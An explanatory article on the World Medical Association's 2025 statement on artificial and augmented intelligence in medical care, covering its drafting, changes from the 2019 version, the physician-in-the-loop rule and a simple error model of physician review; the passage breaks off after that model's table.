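# The World Medical Association's Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care

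## What is the statement, who issued it and when?

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is an international policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. Its central rule is that a licensed physician must review an AI system's output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations that issues ethical policy for physicians, adopted the statement in Porto, Portugal, in October 2025. The statement is professional policy and is not legally binding. It replaced the WMA's *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019), which delegates rescinded and archived at the same meeting.

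### The World Medical Association

Physicians from 27 countries held the first General Assembly of the World Medical Association (WMA) in Paris in September 1947. When Jung Yul Park took office as WMA president in October 2026, he said their purpose had been to safeguard physicians' professional independence. He put the organisation's size at 117 constituent members and more than 10 million physicians.

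A constituent member is usually a country's national medical association, such as the American Medical Association or the German Medical Association. The number of members changes slightly from year to year. In Porto, for example, the Canadian Medical Association rejoined and bodies from Lebanon and Iran became members. The 10 million are the physicians these associations represent, nearly all of whom take part in WMA policy only through their association's delegates.

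The World Medical Association (WMA) is separate from the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency whose members are governments. The WMA's *Council Member Orientation Guide* (2025), a handbook for members of its governing body, acknowledges that even physicians often confuse the two.

### How the WMA makes a policy

The World Medical Association (2024) defines three types of policy in its procedural rules. A resolution responds to a specific and usually urgent situation. For example, the Porto assembly passed one calling on the Israeli government to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Declarations and statements are meant to last and to apply everywhere. A declaration is broad in scope, while a statement covers a narrower subject, such as antimicrobial resistance, body searches of prisoners or, here, AI. Both follow the same procedure. According to *WMA's Policies on Ethical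 and Social Issues*, the organisation had 37 declarations, 111 statements and 57 resolutions in October 2024.

A proposal can come from a national association, the WMA's associate members or a standing committee of the Council, the WMA's governing body. A review committee first checks that the proposal fits the WMA's mission and does not duplicate or contradict existing policy. A standing committee then gives the draft a first reading and usually sends it to all the national associations for written comments. A rapporteur or working group turns those comments into a compromise draft. The chair of the Council appoints working groups of up to six members and is supposed to balance regions and known points of view when choosing the members.

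The compromise draft goes back to the committee, which can approve it, amend it or order another round, and several rounds are common. The draft then goes to the Council, which has much the same choices, and then to the General Assembly, the yearly meeting of all constituent members, which makes the final decision. Under the World Medical Association's rules, an adopted policy should reflect a general consensus among the national associations.

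This way of working may explain why several of the AI statement's larger promises carry qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "as far as possible". Associations working under very different laws and budgets had to be able to accept it.

The WMA must review every declaration and statement at least once every ten years. It must therefore review the AI statement by October 2035, though the previous version lasted only six years.

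### From the webinars to the vote in Porto

AI was the main public subject of the WMA's Medical Technologies Working Group in 2025. Between January and May, the group ran five webinars, hosted by Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association and Jacob Mathew of the Kuwait Medical Association. Mathew and Ehrenfeld described the series in the December 2025 issue of the *World Medical Journal*, the official journal of the World Medical Association (2025). The series began with basic terms, then covered law and ethics, clinical uses, the development of tools, and global equity. The first session, on 30 January, discussed the 2019 statement and whether AI will replace doctors, according to notes in the World Medical Association's *WMA Webinar #1* (2025).

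Parts of these discussions resemble clauses in the later text. The second webinar, with Barry Solaiman of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, covered who is responsible for a clinical error to which an AI system contributed. Physicians often end up with the liability, and the view at the session was that this imbalance could not last. The 2025 statement calls for shared and proportional accountability. At the fourth webinar, Nathalie Bloch of the Sheba Medical Center in Israel argued that tools work best when clinicians help to shape them from the beginning, and the statement has a clause to that effect. However, the webinars were meant to teach physicians. The overlap is evidence of what people inside the WMA were discussing that spring, but it does not establish who drafted which clause.

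The statement went through its final stages of approval at the 76th General Assembly, held in Porto from 8 to 11 October 2025. On 9 October the Socio-Medical Affairs Committee, under Zion Hagay of the Israeli Medical Association, approved it along with policies on ageing, physician well-being and other subjects. The committee handles medical and social questions that are not primarily ethical, so it was a slightly odd choice for a document made up largely of ethical principles. On 11 October the General Assembly adopted without amendment everything that the Council had forwarded. In its summary of the meeting, the World Medical Association (2025) counted 21 policies and two governance documents.

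Also on 9 October, the Portuguese Medical Association, which was the host, held a scientific session on AI in medical practice. It came too late to do much to the wording, since the committee dealt with the text that same day and the Assembly changed nothing two days later. The report of the session in the World Medical Association's journal is still useful as a record of what senior physicians at the meeting thought:

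- António Vaz Carneiro, who coordinates the Portuguese association's AI commission, gave the keynote. He saw promise in prediction and precision medicine and urged a strict approach to research and development.
- Mzulungile Nodikida, chief executive of the South African Medical Association, described the many separate electronic record systems in his country's provinces and private sector, and the need to train teams and build institutional capacity.
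- Tomás Cobo, president of the Spanish General Medical Council, warned of overreliance and of errors when a model meets unfamiliar conditions.
- Rui Nunes, a bioethicist, wanted a supranational system to evaluate AI applications and manage their risks.
- Ana Pina, also of the Portuguese association, argued for teams with mixed expertise that would monitor and govern AI together.

The last two, on regulation and teams, went somewhat further than the adopted text, or in a different direction. The WMA asks only that AI policies be consistent across jurisdictions as far as possible. It also wants other licensed professionals consulted, but leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician.

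The WMA's published report of the assembly records no dispute over the AI statement; the liveliest debate was about Gaza and medical neutrality in war. This is weak evidence of unanimity, because Magda Mihaila, the WMA's communications manager, wrote the report as a summary, not as minutes, and associations normally raise objections earlier, in written comments to the Council's members. On 10 October, the day before the vote, the outgoing president, Ashok Philip, told delegates that healthcare teams need leaders, "and those leaders must be doctors". He was criticising the replacement of doctors by physician associates and interference by administrators and insurers. He did not mention AI, but his concern about who holds authority over care is close to the one behind the statement's central rule.

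The World Medical Association (WMA) announced the new policy from Geneva on 14 October 2025. In its press release, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration* (2025), Council chair Jack Resneck Jr. of the American Medical Association said that "physicians must stay in control of clinical decisions".

The records differ in small ways. The journal's report calls the Porto meeting the 78th General Assembly, but the statement itself and the WMA's other documents call it the 76th. The report lists 53 national associations as present, while the WMA's summary lists 54. The report also includes the AI text under the old title, as a revised statement on augmented intelligence, although the Assembly formally adopted a new document and archived the old one.

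The text has not changed since it was adopted in Porto. The next General Assembly, in Rotterdam in October 2026, adopted a statement on false health information that deals partly with chatbots, but did not revise the AI statement. On 28 November 2026, the World Medical Association's (2026) list of statements still showed the Porto adoption and no later revision, so the statement was not new that month.

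### What the text contains

The statement begins with a short preamble and a set of definitions. The rule of physician review appears in the definitions, not in the recommendations. Nine guiding principles follow, including human-centricity, accountability, safe deployment and environmental impact. The statement then covers the duties of physicians, the rights of patients, regulation and liability, the introduction of tools into clinics, the handling of data, medical education, research, and international cooperation. It ends with recommendations for six audiences: physicians and their associations, healthcare facilities, technology developers, regulators and policymakers, educational institutions, and researchers. Healthcare facilities get a full paragraph, including advice against making AI use a condition of licensure or reimbursement, while educational institutions and researchers get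 a sentence each. The statement also lists payers, such as health insurers, in its audience but has no separate recommendation for them.

The statement covers all uses of AI in medicine, including research. For administrative and educational uses, the WMA asks more loosely for responsible application and appropriate human oversight. It defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as learning or recognising patterns. It uses "augmented intelligence" to mean AI designed to support human abilities in healthcare rather than replace them. Because the term describes a purpose rather than a technology, the same program could count as augmented intelligence in one hospital and as a substitute for staff in another.

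An appendix briefly defines the main technical terms. Machine learning is the method behind most current medical AI. To build software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, a developer supplies many X-rays that physicians have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well. The system relies on patterns in these examples rather than on rules a programmer wrote for what pneumonia looks like. It may therefore do worse on patients unlike those in the examples, and its makers may be unable to explain in plain terms why it gave a particular answer.

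Generative AI produces new content, which in medicine might be draft consultation notes or a suggested treatment plan. Many of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. They can then write passages of their own, including answers that are fluent but false.

A foundation model, which the WMA calls a "foundational model", is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products. One model might underlie a note-taking tool, a chatbot for patients and an aid to diagnosis, so a fault in it can appear in all three. The WMA concludes that these models need continuing oversight in each field of use. Its description of them as "continuously trained" is imprecise, since developers usually release a fixed version and later replace it. The appendix also covers narrow AI, meaning a system with one defined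 clinical or administrative task. The categories overlap. A large language model, for example, is a product of machine learning, generates text and can serve as a foundation model.

For much of its ethical content the statement relies on four older WMA declarations:

- The Declaration of Seoul concerns professional autonomy and clinical independence, and supports the clause on physicians' judgement.
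- The Declaration of Lisbon sets out the rights of the patient, including the rights to information and self-determination on which the consent clauses build.
- The Declaration of Taipei covers health databases and biobanks, and supplies the standard for handling identifiable patient data.
- The Declaration of Helsinki contains the ethical principles for medical research involving human participants, which apply equally when the research involves AI.

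Two of the four were due for revision when the Assembly met. The Medical Ethics Committee decided in Porto that the Lisbon declaration needed a major revision and set up a working group, and the WMA had scheduled a first expert meeting on revising the Taipei declaration for 4 to 6 December 2025. Neither revision was among the new and revised policies that the WMA listed in November 2026. The AI statement cites both declarations by name, without a date, so new versions could change what it requires on consent and data even if its own wording stays the same.

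## What changed from the 2019 statement?

In the 2019 statement, the WMA described what AI might do for medicine and mostly asked national medical associations to advocate for good AI. In the 2025 statement, it set out duties for physicians, hospitals, developers, regulators and others. Both documents use "augmented intelligence" as their central term, which came to the WMA from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States.

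### Where "augmented intelligence" came from

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted its first policy on AI in June 2018 and called the subject "augmented intelligence" throughout, a term IBM already used. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, wrote in *Learning to trust AI systems* that the company preferred "augmented" to "artificial" intelligence because its systems were meant to extend human expertise, not to replicate human intelligence. IBM made the same point to the White House in 2016, and the AMA's board quoted it in the report behind the 2018 policy. That report is included in the AMA's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), a letter to the US government. It also mentions that experts from IBM Watson, the company's AI business, met all seven of the AMA's councils in 2017. IBM wanted doctors to use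 its software and the AMA represented doctors, so both had reason to like a word that did not suggest replacement.

The board's main argument for describing AI tools as augmenting human intelligence was that the tools of the foreseeable future were narrow. A bill then before Congress distinguished narrow AI, which handles one kind of task such as translation or image recognition, from general AI, which would match a human across the whole range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. Three experts had told a House subcommittee in February 2018 that general AI was decades away. The board also predicted that a good clinician working with machine learning would outperform either alone. Its reason for wanting a policy at all was political, as it believed the AMA was at a "strategic disadvantage" in the public debate without one.

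The argument from narrowness was weak even in 2018, because a system with only one task can still replace the person who used to do that task. The American Medical Association more or less conceded this in *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019). Its board explained that its leaders had considered "artificial intelligence", but its delegates had settled on "augmented" as the better description of such systems, "whether assistive or fully autonomous". In this usage, software that gives a definitive diagnosis by itself still counts as augmented intelligence, because it extends what the health system as a whole can do.

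By 2025 the World Medical Association (WMA) no longer justified the term "augmented intelligence" by claiming that medical AI is narrow. The new statement's appendix lists narrow AI as one entry alongside generative and foundation models. The WMA now defends the term because it marks the physician as the final decision-maker and "enables more effective advocacy" with policymakers and regulators who would otherwise just say "AI".

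### How much of the 2019 statement came from the AMA

The statement that the World Medical Association (2019) adopted in Tbilisi closely follows the AMA's reports. Its sentence introducing "augmented intelligence" as the more appropriate term in health care and its passage about AI as a "transformative set of tools" are nearly the same as passages in the AMA's 2018 report. Its explanation of how machine learning systems learn from training data closely matches the AMA's 2019 report, which AMA delegates took up that June, four months before the Tbilisi meeting. The AMA's 2018 passages clearly came first, but the order is less certain for the 2019 ones because WMA drafts circulate for months and the AMA may have been contributing to both documents at once.

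Some of the same people were involved in both periods. Jack Resneck Jr. presented the 2019 report as chair of the American Medical Association (AMA) board, and he chaired the WMA's Council when the 2025 statement passed. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a host of the WMA's 2025 webinars, had spoken for the AMA's board in the AMA press release *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, calling the human clinician "irreplaceable". This does not show who drafted the WMA's texts.

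The WMA's sentence about the purpose of augmented intelligence matches the AMA's, except that it omits the words about assistive and fully autonomous systems. A footnote also limits "health care AI" to systems that "augment, not replace, the work of clinicians", so the WMA uses the AMA's term more narrowly than the AMA did.

### The two texts compared

The 2019 statement has a long preamble, sections on opportunities and challenges, and seven recommendations. Three recommendations are for the WMA itself. The other four are for its member associations, and three of those begin with "advocate". The statement also includes some firmer language, such as a requirement that developers and regulators ensure proper disclosure of a system's benefits and limits, but this language is in the section on challenges, where it reads more like commentary.

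The 2025 statement is roughly twice as long as the 2019 one, and most of its clauses set out a duty or a right. Between the two statements, in October 2023, the World Medical Association (WMA) sent all its members a survey on their views of AI and their readiness for it, according to its *Activity Report to the 229th WMA Council Session* (2025). The WMA developed the survey with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published the results in November 2024.

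In the table below, a change is substantive if a person or organisation could follow the 2019 statement fully without meeting the 2025 one, or if the 2025 statement covers systems that the 2019 one left out. All other changes are changes in emphasis.

| Subject | 2019 statement | 2025 statement | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of AI outputs | AI augments care by physicians; no rule on review | A licensed physician reviews outputs and has final authority | Substance |
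| Autonomous systems | Outside the definition of health care AI | Acceptable in well-defined tasks, under human accountability | Substance |
| Refusal by patients | Nothing | A right to refuse AI and ask for human-only assessment, where feasible | Substance |
| Insurers | Nothing | Patients can dispute insurers' use of AI in decisions on care, payment and coverage | Substance |
| Data about clinicians | Nothing | Limits on purpose, a consent requirement and a ban on punitive use | Substance |
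| Clinical skills | Nothing on keeping existing skills | Physicians keep core skills; hospitals prepare for AI failures | Substance |
| Training in AI | Encourages a review of curricula | AI in all undergraduate curricula and mandatory continuing training | Substance |
| Liability | Falls on developers and those who mandate AI | Shared among developers, physicians and organisations | Substance |
| Monitoring after deployment | No specific duty | Continuous monitoring | Substance |
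| Environmental impact | Nothing | Careful consideration and a commitment to sustainability | Emphasis |
| Generative AI | Nothing | A definition in the appendix | Emphasis |

The physician-in-the-loop rule is the largest change. Under the 2019 statement, a hospital could have let a nurse or technician act on an AI output, provided the system supported clinicians in general. The stricter wording seems to have come late. In the notes to its webinars of January and February 2025, which begin with *Introduction to AI in Medicine* (2025), the World Medical Association (WMA) still used the general phrase "human in the loop", although it had physicians in mind. In the February notes, it also wrote that AI "should not function as an independent actor in patient care". By October, the WMA had specified a licensed physician and, in the preamble, had allowed AI some independence. The notes are teaching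 material, so they are only a rough guide to the thinking behind the statement.

The clause on skills has a clear precedent. In 2023 the World Medical Association (WMA) revised its policy on medical technology, now called the Declaration of Kigali, to say that physicians must maintain and update their expertise and must "not be replaced by medical technology". That declaration mostly concerned proficiency with new tools. The 2025 statement also addresses deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on a tool. The WMA wants physicians to be able to do essential tasks without AI, and it asks healthcare organisations to support this with simulation exercises, periodic practice and written procedures for when a system fails. This is one of the more demanding additions because these measures require money and staff time.

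### New protections for physicians

Several additions protect physicians as well as patients, and the longest concerns data about clinicians. AI systems can record a physician's keystrokes, voice, prescribing habits and speed of work, and the WMA worries that employers will use these records for surveillance. Under the 2025 statement, an organisation may use data that identify a clinician only for clinical, educational or quality-improvement purposes that it has disclosed and the clinician has agreed to. It may not use them to punish clinicians or to set unrealistic quotas. Any secondary use, such as commercial analysis, needs a separate ethical review and consent.

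These limits may be hard to reconcile with another new clause, which calls for hospitals to track AI recommendations and how they relate to final clinical decisions. Hospitals could see from such a log which physicians accept nearly every suggestion, perhaps without reading it. They could use the log for training if their physicians had agreed to that. Read literally, though, the ban on punitive use would prevent them from disciplining a physician based on the log, even for serious neglect. The drafting is also a little odd. The clause on patient data calls for "the same ethical safeguards applied to clinician data", which the WMA sets out in detail only in the next clause. In a document on medical ethics, one would expect the safeguards for patients to be the model for those of clinicians.

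The objection to compulsory AI also serves physicians' interests, and it dates back to at least 2018. That year, the American Academy of Pediatrics put a resolution to the American Medical Association (AMA) that sought, among other things, to keep AI from becoming a requirement in every patient's care. In its 2019 report, the AMA's board argued that good technology needs no mandate, and that mandates and penalties for badly designed technology had fuelled burnout among physicians. It recommended that the AMA oppose any policy making AI use "a condition of licensure, participation, payment, or coverage". Delegates endorsed a set of recommendations on AI at that year's meeting, as the AMA announced in *Put augmented intelligence in practice of medicine*.

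The WMA's 2019 statement addressed mandates to use AI only in its liability wording, which would have made those who mandate AI liable for its errors. The 2025 statement drops that wording and objects to mandates directly, in wording very close to the AMA's. But the AMA named payers, hospitals, health systems and governments, while the WMA's objection is in its recommendation for healthcare facilities. Facilities do not usually license physicians or decide what insurers will reimburse, so the objection does not cover the bodies most likely to make AI use a condition of licensure or reimbursement.

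Under the clause on patients' rights, patients must be able to dispute AI recommendations they believe are wrong and to seek redress, and the WMA extends this to insurers' use of AI in decisions on care, payment and coverage. This widens the scope of the 2019 statement, which dealt with AI almost entirely as a tool for clinicians and health organisations. The clause gives patients a way to contest a decision after it is made, but sets no specific limits on how insurers may use AI.

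### Environmental impact and generative AI

The environmental principle is new but undemanding. The WMA wants organisations to consider environmental responsibility alongside clinical validation, but it sets no measure of energy or water use, no threshold and no duty to report. A hospital could therefore claim to have complied after a single discussion, even if that discussion had no effect on its decision to buy a system.

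The 2025 statement mentions generative AI only in its appendix, even though the WMA's first webinar that year had a whole section on it. The appendix adds a definition of the term but no new duty. The statement's general rules on validation, transparency and physician review apply to generative systems, but it has no rule for their particular faults, such as fluent answers that are false. Of the eight terms in the 2019 glossary, only machine learning has an entry in the new appendix, while augmented and artificial intelligence have moved to the main text.

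### From excluding autonomous AI to accepting some of it

The WMA's 2019 statement excluded autonomous systems by definition. It used "AI" to mean augmented intelligence throughout, and its footnote limited health care AI to systems that do not replace clinicians' work. The policy therefore did not cover software that made a diagnosis with no clinician involved. The statement neither prohibited such software nor included any safeguard for the patients it affected, though a reader might infer that the WMA disapproved of it. The US Food and Drug Administration had already authorised a first autonomous system, as the AMA's 2019 report noted.

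In 2025 the World Medical Association (WMA) defined artificial intelligence and augmented intelligence separately. It also accepted in the preamble that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, "but always under human accountability". A later clause says that how explainable a system must be depends partly on how autonomous it is. This moves the WMA part of the way back towards the AMA's broader usage of 2019. The change is substantive because the WMA's policy now covers autonomous systems. It is much less clear how this fits with the rule that a physician must review every output that shapes care. In its press release, the WMA stressed the physician's ultimate authority and did not mention independent tasks.

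### What the WMA left out

The 2025 statement omits some useful parts of the 2019 one. It drops the section on opportunities, which included hopes for more productive hospitals and AI coaching for medical students. It also drops the demand that AI systems be reproducible, meaning that others can repeat a developer's work and get the same results. The 2019 statement warned that anonymisation does not protect patients well enough, but the 2025 statement relies on it in several places.

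The 2025 statement also drops the distinction between "locked" and "continuously learning" systems. A locked system changes only when its developer updates it, while a continuously learning system keeps changing as it processes data from new patients. The AMA's 2019 report explained why this matters. A system that keeps learning may adapt to the local population, but its rates of false alarms and missed cases can also shift, so its pre-release test results may no longer apply. A locked system avoids that problem but can become less accurate as patients or practices change. In 2019 the WMA told physicians that it was important to know which kind they had. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 statement is that AI systems "may appear to learn and adapt without continuous human input", which would not help a hospital identify which kind it had bought.

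## What does "physician-in-the-loop" require?

In a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, a person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect. The World Medical Association (WMA) defines "physician-in-the-loop" as a stricter version in which a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect clinical care. Read literally, this rule is very demanding, and other passages in the 2025 statement fit a milder one.

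### The parts of the definition

The reviewer must be a licensed physician, so a nurse or pharmacist does not qualify, however well they know the tool. But any licensed physician seems to be enough. Although the WMA wants all physicians to be literate in AI, it does not require the reviewer to have met the patient or to work in the relevant specialty. A hospital could therefore formally comply by paying a physician in another city to approve the AI's outputs.

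The review must cover "all AI outputs", but the WMA does not define an output. A drafted letter is clearly one. It is less clear what counts when software recalculates a patient's risk score every few minutes and alerts staff only if the score crosses a threshold. The absence of an alarm also affects care, because staff may be slower to check on that patient. A physician can review each alarm, but checking whether the software missed anyone would mean reassessing every patient, which the hospital probably bought the software to avoid.

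The physician must also review the output before it shapes clinical care, so the rule doesn't cover outputs that never shape care. A forecast of missed appointments, for example, would normally come under the WMA's looser standard for administrative systems. But "shape" is broad enough to include software that only reorders a radiologist's list of scans, because the patient at the bottom of the list waits longer, even though the radiologist will eventually read every scan.

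Final authority means that the physician can accept, change or reject an output. It is separate from review, because a hospital's medical director can have authority over thousands of outputs without having seen one, and a junior doctor can read an output carefully but have no power to change or reject it. The definition requires both review and final authority, but the World Medical Association's press release omits the duty to review.

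The WMA says patients and all clinicians should have ways to question, review or override AI recommendations "when appropriate". This power is weaker than the physician's, because only a physician may approve an output, while a nurse, for example, may only stop one that looks wrong.

When a team provides care, the physician should make sure that "all relevant licensed professionals are adequately consulted". The WMA does not explain who is relevant or how much consultation is adequate. Asking the ward nurse whether an alert fits the patient's condition would presumably be enough. The professionals consulted contribute to the review but cannot replace the physician, so a hospital cannot use this clause to hand the physician's work to them.

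### Two readings

The strict reading requires a physician to look at every output before anyone acts on it. A supervisory reading requires a physician to answer for the system as a whole, by deciding where to use it, setting its limits and checking its results, but allows individual outputs to take effect without a physician seeing them.

The strict reading has plainer support because the definition combines "must", "all" and "before". The WMA also calls the definition a "principle" in two later clauses, so it does more than define a term. In one, the WMA writes that final responsibility for diagnosis, indication (the reason for giving a treatment) and therapy must always lie with the physician.

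The supervisory reading rests mainly on the preamble, which allows AI to work independently on well-defined tasks. The AI would not be working independently if a physician had to approve each output. The preamble also calls for human accountability rather than physician review. The clause on explainability also supports this reading, because it refers to the "degree of autonomy granted to the system", which would make little sense if nobody could grant any.

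The scope clause might remove the conflict, but its punctuation allows two interpretations. The WMA intends the statement to apply to all uses of AI in medicine "where AI primarily augments human decision-making". If those words limit the scope, a system that acts alone is outside the statement and needs no physician's review. But the rules on validation, monitoring and patients' rights would not apply to it either, which would largely bring back the gap in the 2019 statement. If the words only describe what medical AI usually does, the statement covers autonomous systems and the conflict remains.

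The most workable interpretation is probably that a physician reviews every output by default, with exceptions for a few tasks that the AI may perform independently. The WMA does not list these tasks or say who should choose them. The appendix's category of narrow AI can't substitute for such a list, because a narrow system can still do something dangerous. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the European Union's AI Act, proposes a more usable test, which is to set oversight in proportion to the potential harm to the patient. It accepts that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, but would keep a human reviewer for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions.

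### Four cases

The WMA's appendix counts "documentation drafts" as clinical content, including visit notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. On the strict reading, a physician must read the draft before anyone relies on it for treatment. On the supervisory reading, the physician could check a sample of notes and let the rest stand. The strict reading seems better here, because an unchecked note that omits a drug allergy can harm the patient at the next visit. But it is awkward when a nurse conducted the visit, because the physician who has to review the note was not in the room, while the nurse heard the conversation and can spot a mistake.

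Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can worsen within hours. Suppose hospital software checks vital signs and blood results for sepsis and alerts the ward nurse. Under the strict reading, taken literally, the nurse could not act on the alert until a physician had reviewed it. The nurse could not even check on that patient before the others, because the alert would have shaped that care. A sensible hospital would let the nurse examine the patient and call the physician, who would then decide on antibiotics. Under the supervisory reading, physicians could also approve a protocol in advance, so that the nurse could take blood samples as soon as the alert arrived. Nurses' organisations describe the nurse's role in stronger terms than the WMA does. ANA-New York (2026), the New York affiliate of the American Nurses Association, calls the nurse "the last line of defense", the person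 who makes the final safety decision at the patient's side.

An automated insulin pump takes readings from a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose. If it does this every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day for one patient, and no physician could approve each of them first. The pump is therefore incompatible with the strict reading. It fits the supervisory reading well, because a physician prescribes the pump, sets the glucose target and dose limits, and reviews the records at later appointments. Adjusting insulin within set limits is also a good example of a specific, well-defined task. A manufacturer might argue that its pump runs on a conventional control formula and is not AI. The WMA defines AI by tasks that normally require human intelligence, but this does not settle the question, because people without such a pump have to work out their own doses.

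The symptom chatbot is the hardest case. A person at home describes chest pain, and the chatbot advises rest or an ambulance. No physician reviews the answer, so the chatbot fails the strict reading if its advice counts as shaping clinical care. If clinical care begins only when a clinician is involved, the rule would not cover the worst outcome, which is false reassurance that keeps a sick person at home. The supervisory reading would require a physician who is responsible for the chatbot, perhaps a medical director at the company that runs it. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such person. The preamble requires only "human accountability", which a company could claim to provide through its ordinary managers.

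Developers can avoid the problem by sending the chatbot's output to a physician. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes Symptio, a system that questions patients about their symptoms and organises the answers for outpatient care. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment, and a physician can correct or reject everything it produces. This design satisfies both readings, but only for people who already have access to a physician.

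### How long would strict review take?

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI tools in a clinic produce 400 outputs a day, such as draft notes, suggested replies to patients and alerts, and that a physician needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 3 hours 20 minutes, about 42% of an eight-hour day. If five physicians shared the work, each would spend 40 minutes on it.

At ten seconds per output, the total falls to about 67 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to compare a draft with a patient's record. At two minutes, it rises to 13 hours 20 minutes. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) offers a little evidence that careful review is slow. In its pilot study, three physicians reviewed 24 cases using a single-page interface designed for quick checking, with automatic flags for urgent problems. Review still took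 about as long as writing the reports by hand. The study was very small, and a one-line alert takes less time to read than a report. But where review uses up all the time a tool saves, the strict reading conflicts with the WMA's principle of reducing administrative burden and avoiding unnecessary cognitive load.

Under the supervisory reading, a physician might instead check a random 5% of the outputs, which is 20 a day and takes ten minutes. If four of the 400 daily outputs are seriously wrong, the sample will include at least one of them on about 19% of days and in about 64% of five-day working weeks. Sampling can show within a few weeks that a system is faulty, but it does little for the patients who received wrong outputs in the meantime. Directing the checks at the riskiest outputs would help, and the pilot study also calls for "selective verification" that preserves accountability.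 Reviewing every output would protect more patients only if physicians usually notice the errors in the outputs they review.

### Where other professions give most of the care

Clinical officers are health workers, common in parts of Africa, who diagnose and treat patients after a shorter training than a physician's. Where national law allows it, a clinical officer running a rural clinic may diagnose pneumonia and prescribe an antibiotic unaided. Under the strict reading, however, if an AI system suggests the same diagnosis, the officer may not act on the suggestion until a physician has reviewed it. A clinic without quick access to a physician could hardly use AI for diagnosis at all.

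Telemedicine is a partial solution. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System*, by Chowhan, Huda and colleagues, describes a tool for rural Rajasthan, India. A consulting doctor reviews every diagnostic output on a dashboard before the electronic prescription becomes final. Strict review is feasible there because the consultation already includes a doctor. It would not help a clinic whose patients never see a doctor, even on a screen. Under the supervisory reading, a district physician could approve a tool for certain conditions, write the protocol for using it and review the records every month.

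The WMA would probably object first to the clinic's staffing, even before considering its AI. In its scope-of-practice policy, revised at the same assembly in Porto, the World Medical Association (2025) insists that diagnosis and prescribing remain the physician's "sole responsibility" and calls physician-led teams the "gold standard". CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, used the same phrase in March 2026. In a press release on the policy, the WMA also warned that poorer communities are often left with non-physician care. The physician-in-the-loop rule therefore extends the WMA's existing view about staff to AI. Yet the WMA also accepts, in the scope-of-practice policy, that one country's solutions may not suit another. In the AI statement, it asks for tools that respond to local resource constraints but makes no exception to physician review for places short of physicians.

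The rule also causes difficulties in well-staffed hospitals. If an AI system suggests how often to turn a bedridden patient to prevent pressure sores, the strict reading requires a physician to review a decision that nurses normally make. Part of a pharmacist's job is to catch prescribers' mistakes, but if software warns a pharmacist that two drugs interact dangerously, a physician must review the warning first, and that physician may be the one who wrote the prescription.

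Nurses have also claimed the final decision. The American Nurses Association (2026) called for nurse-led guardrails on AI after nursing leaders met in April 2026, and listed unclear accountability among the main risks. According to HIT Consultant (2026), a health technology news site, the association's report treats nurses as "the final accountable decision-makers". This is compatible with the WMA's rule if the nurses' claim covers only nursing decisions and the WMA's rule covers only medical ones, but the WMA's definition covers all "clinical care" without separating the two.

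### The wording of May 2026

The WMA has since joined other professions in calling for a broader requirement. On 23 May 2026, it spoke at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, with the other members of the World Health Professions Alliance, which represents dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. The alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026) calls for regulation to ensure that "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority".

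Under this wording, a nurse could have final authority over a sepsis alert, and a pharmacist over a warning about a drug interaction. The wording doesn't require anyone to review each output, so it is closer to the supervisory reading. It also avoids a strange consequence of the WMA's definition. Many countries don't license dentists as physicians, so the definition, read literally, would require a physician to review an AI system's reading of a dental X-ray, unless the WMA doesn't count dentistry as medicine.

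The World Health Professions Alliance had made the same demand in February, in its *Individual statement to the WHO Executive Board 158* (2026). That statement cited the WMA's AI policy for the principle that technology must support the relationship between patients and health professionals, but the policy refers to patients and physicians. The May version no longer cites the policy.

The joint wording does not establish who decides when two licensed professionals disagree. If a physician and a pharmacist differ over a dose that an AI system has suggested, both can claim final authority under the joint wording, but under the WMA's definition the physician decides. Leaving the question open probably made the wording easier for five professions to accept, and the WMA did not change its own definition to match.

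## Does a physician's review make AI-assisted care safer?

The World Medical Association calls physicians' judgement "a practical necessity" when medicine uses AI. Whether their review makes care safer depends on how often they notice the AI's errors and how often they overrule it when it is right. In experiments, physicians with AI usually do better than physicians without it, but they often do no better than the AI alone and sometimes do worse.

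### A simple model of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. A physician reviews every output, catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *r* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that end in error is then:

0.05(1 − *c*) + 0.95*r*

The first term covers the errors the physician misses, and the second covers the errors the physician introduces. The table applies the formula to a careful reviewer and to a poor one.

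| Per 10,000 outputs | No review | *c* = 60%, *r* = 2% | *c* = 30%, *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 500 | 200 | 350 |
| Errors the physician introduces | 0 | 190 | 475 |
| Final errors | 500 (5%) | 390 (3.9%) | 825 (about 8.3%) |

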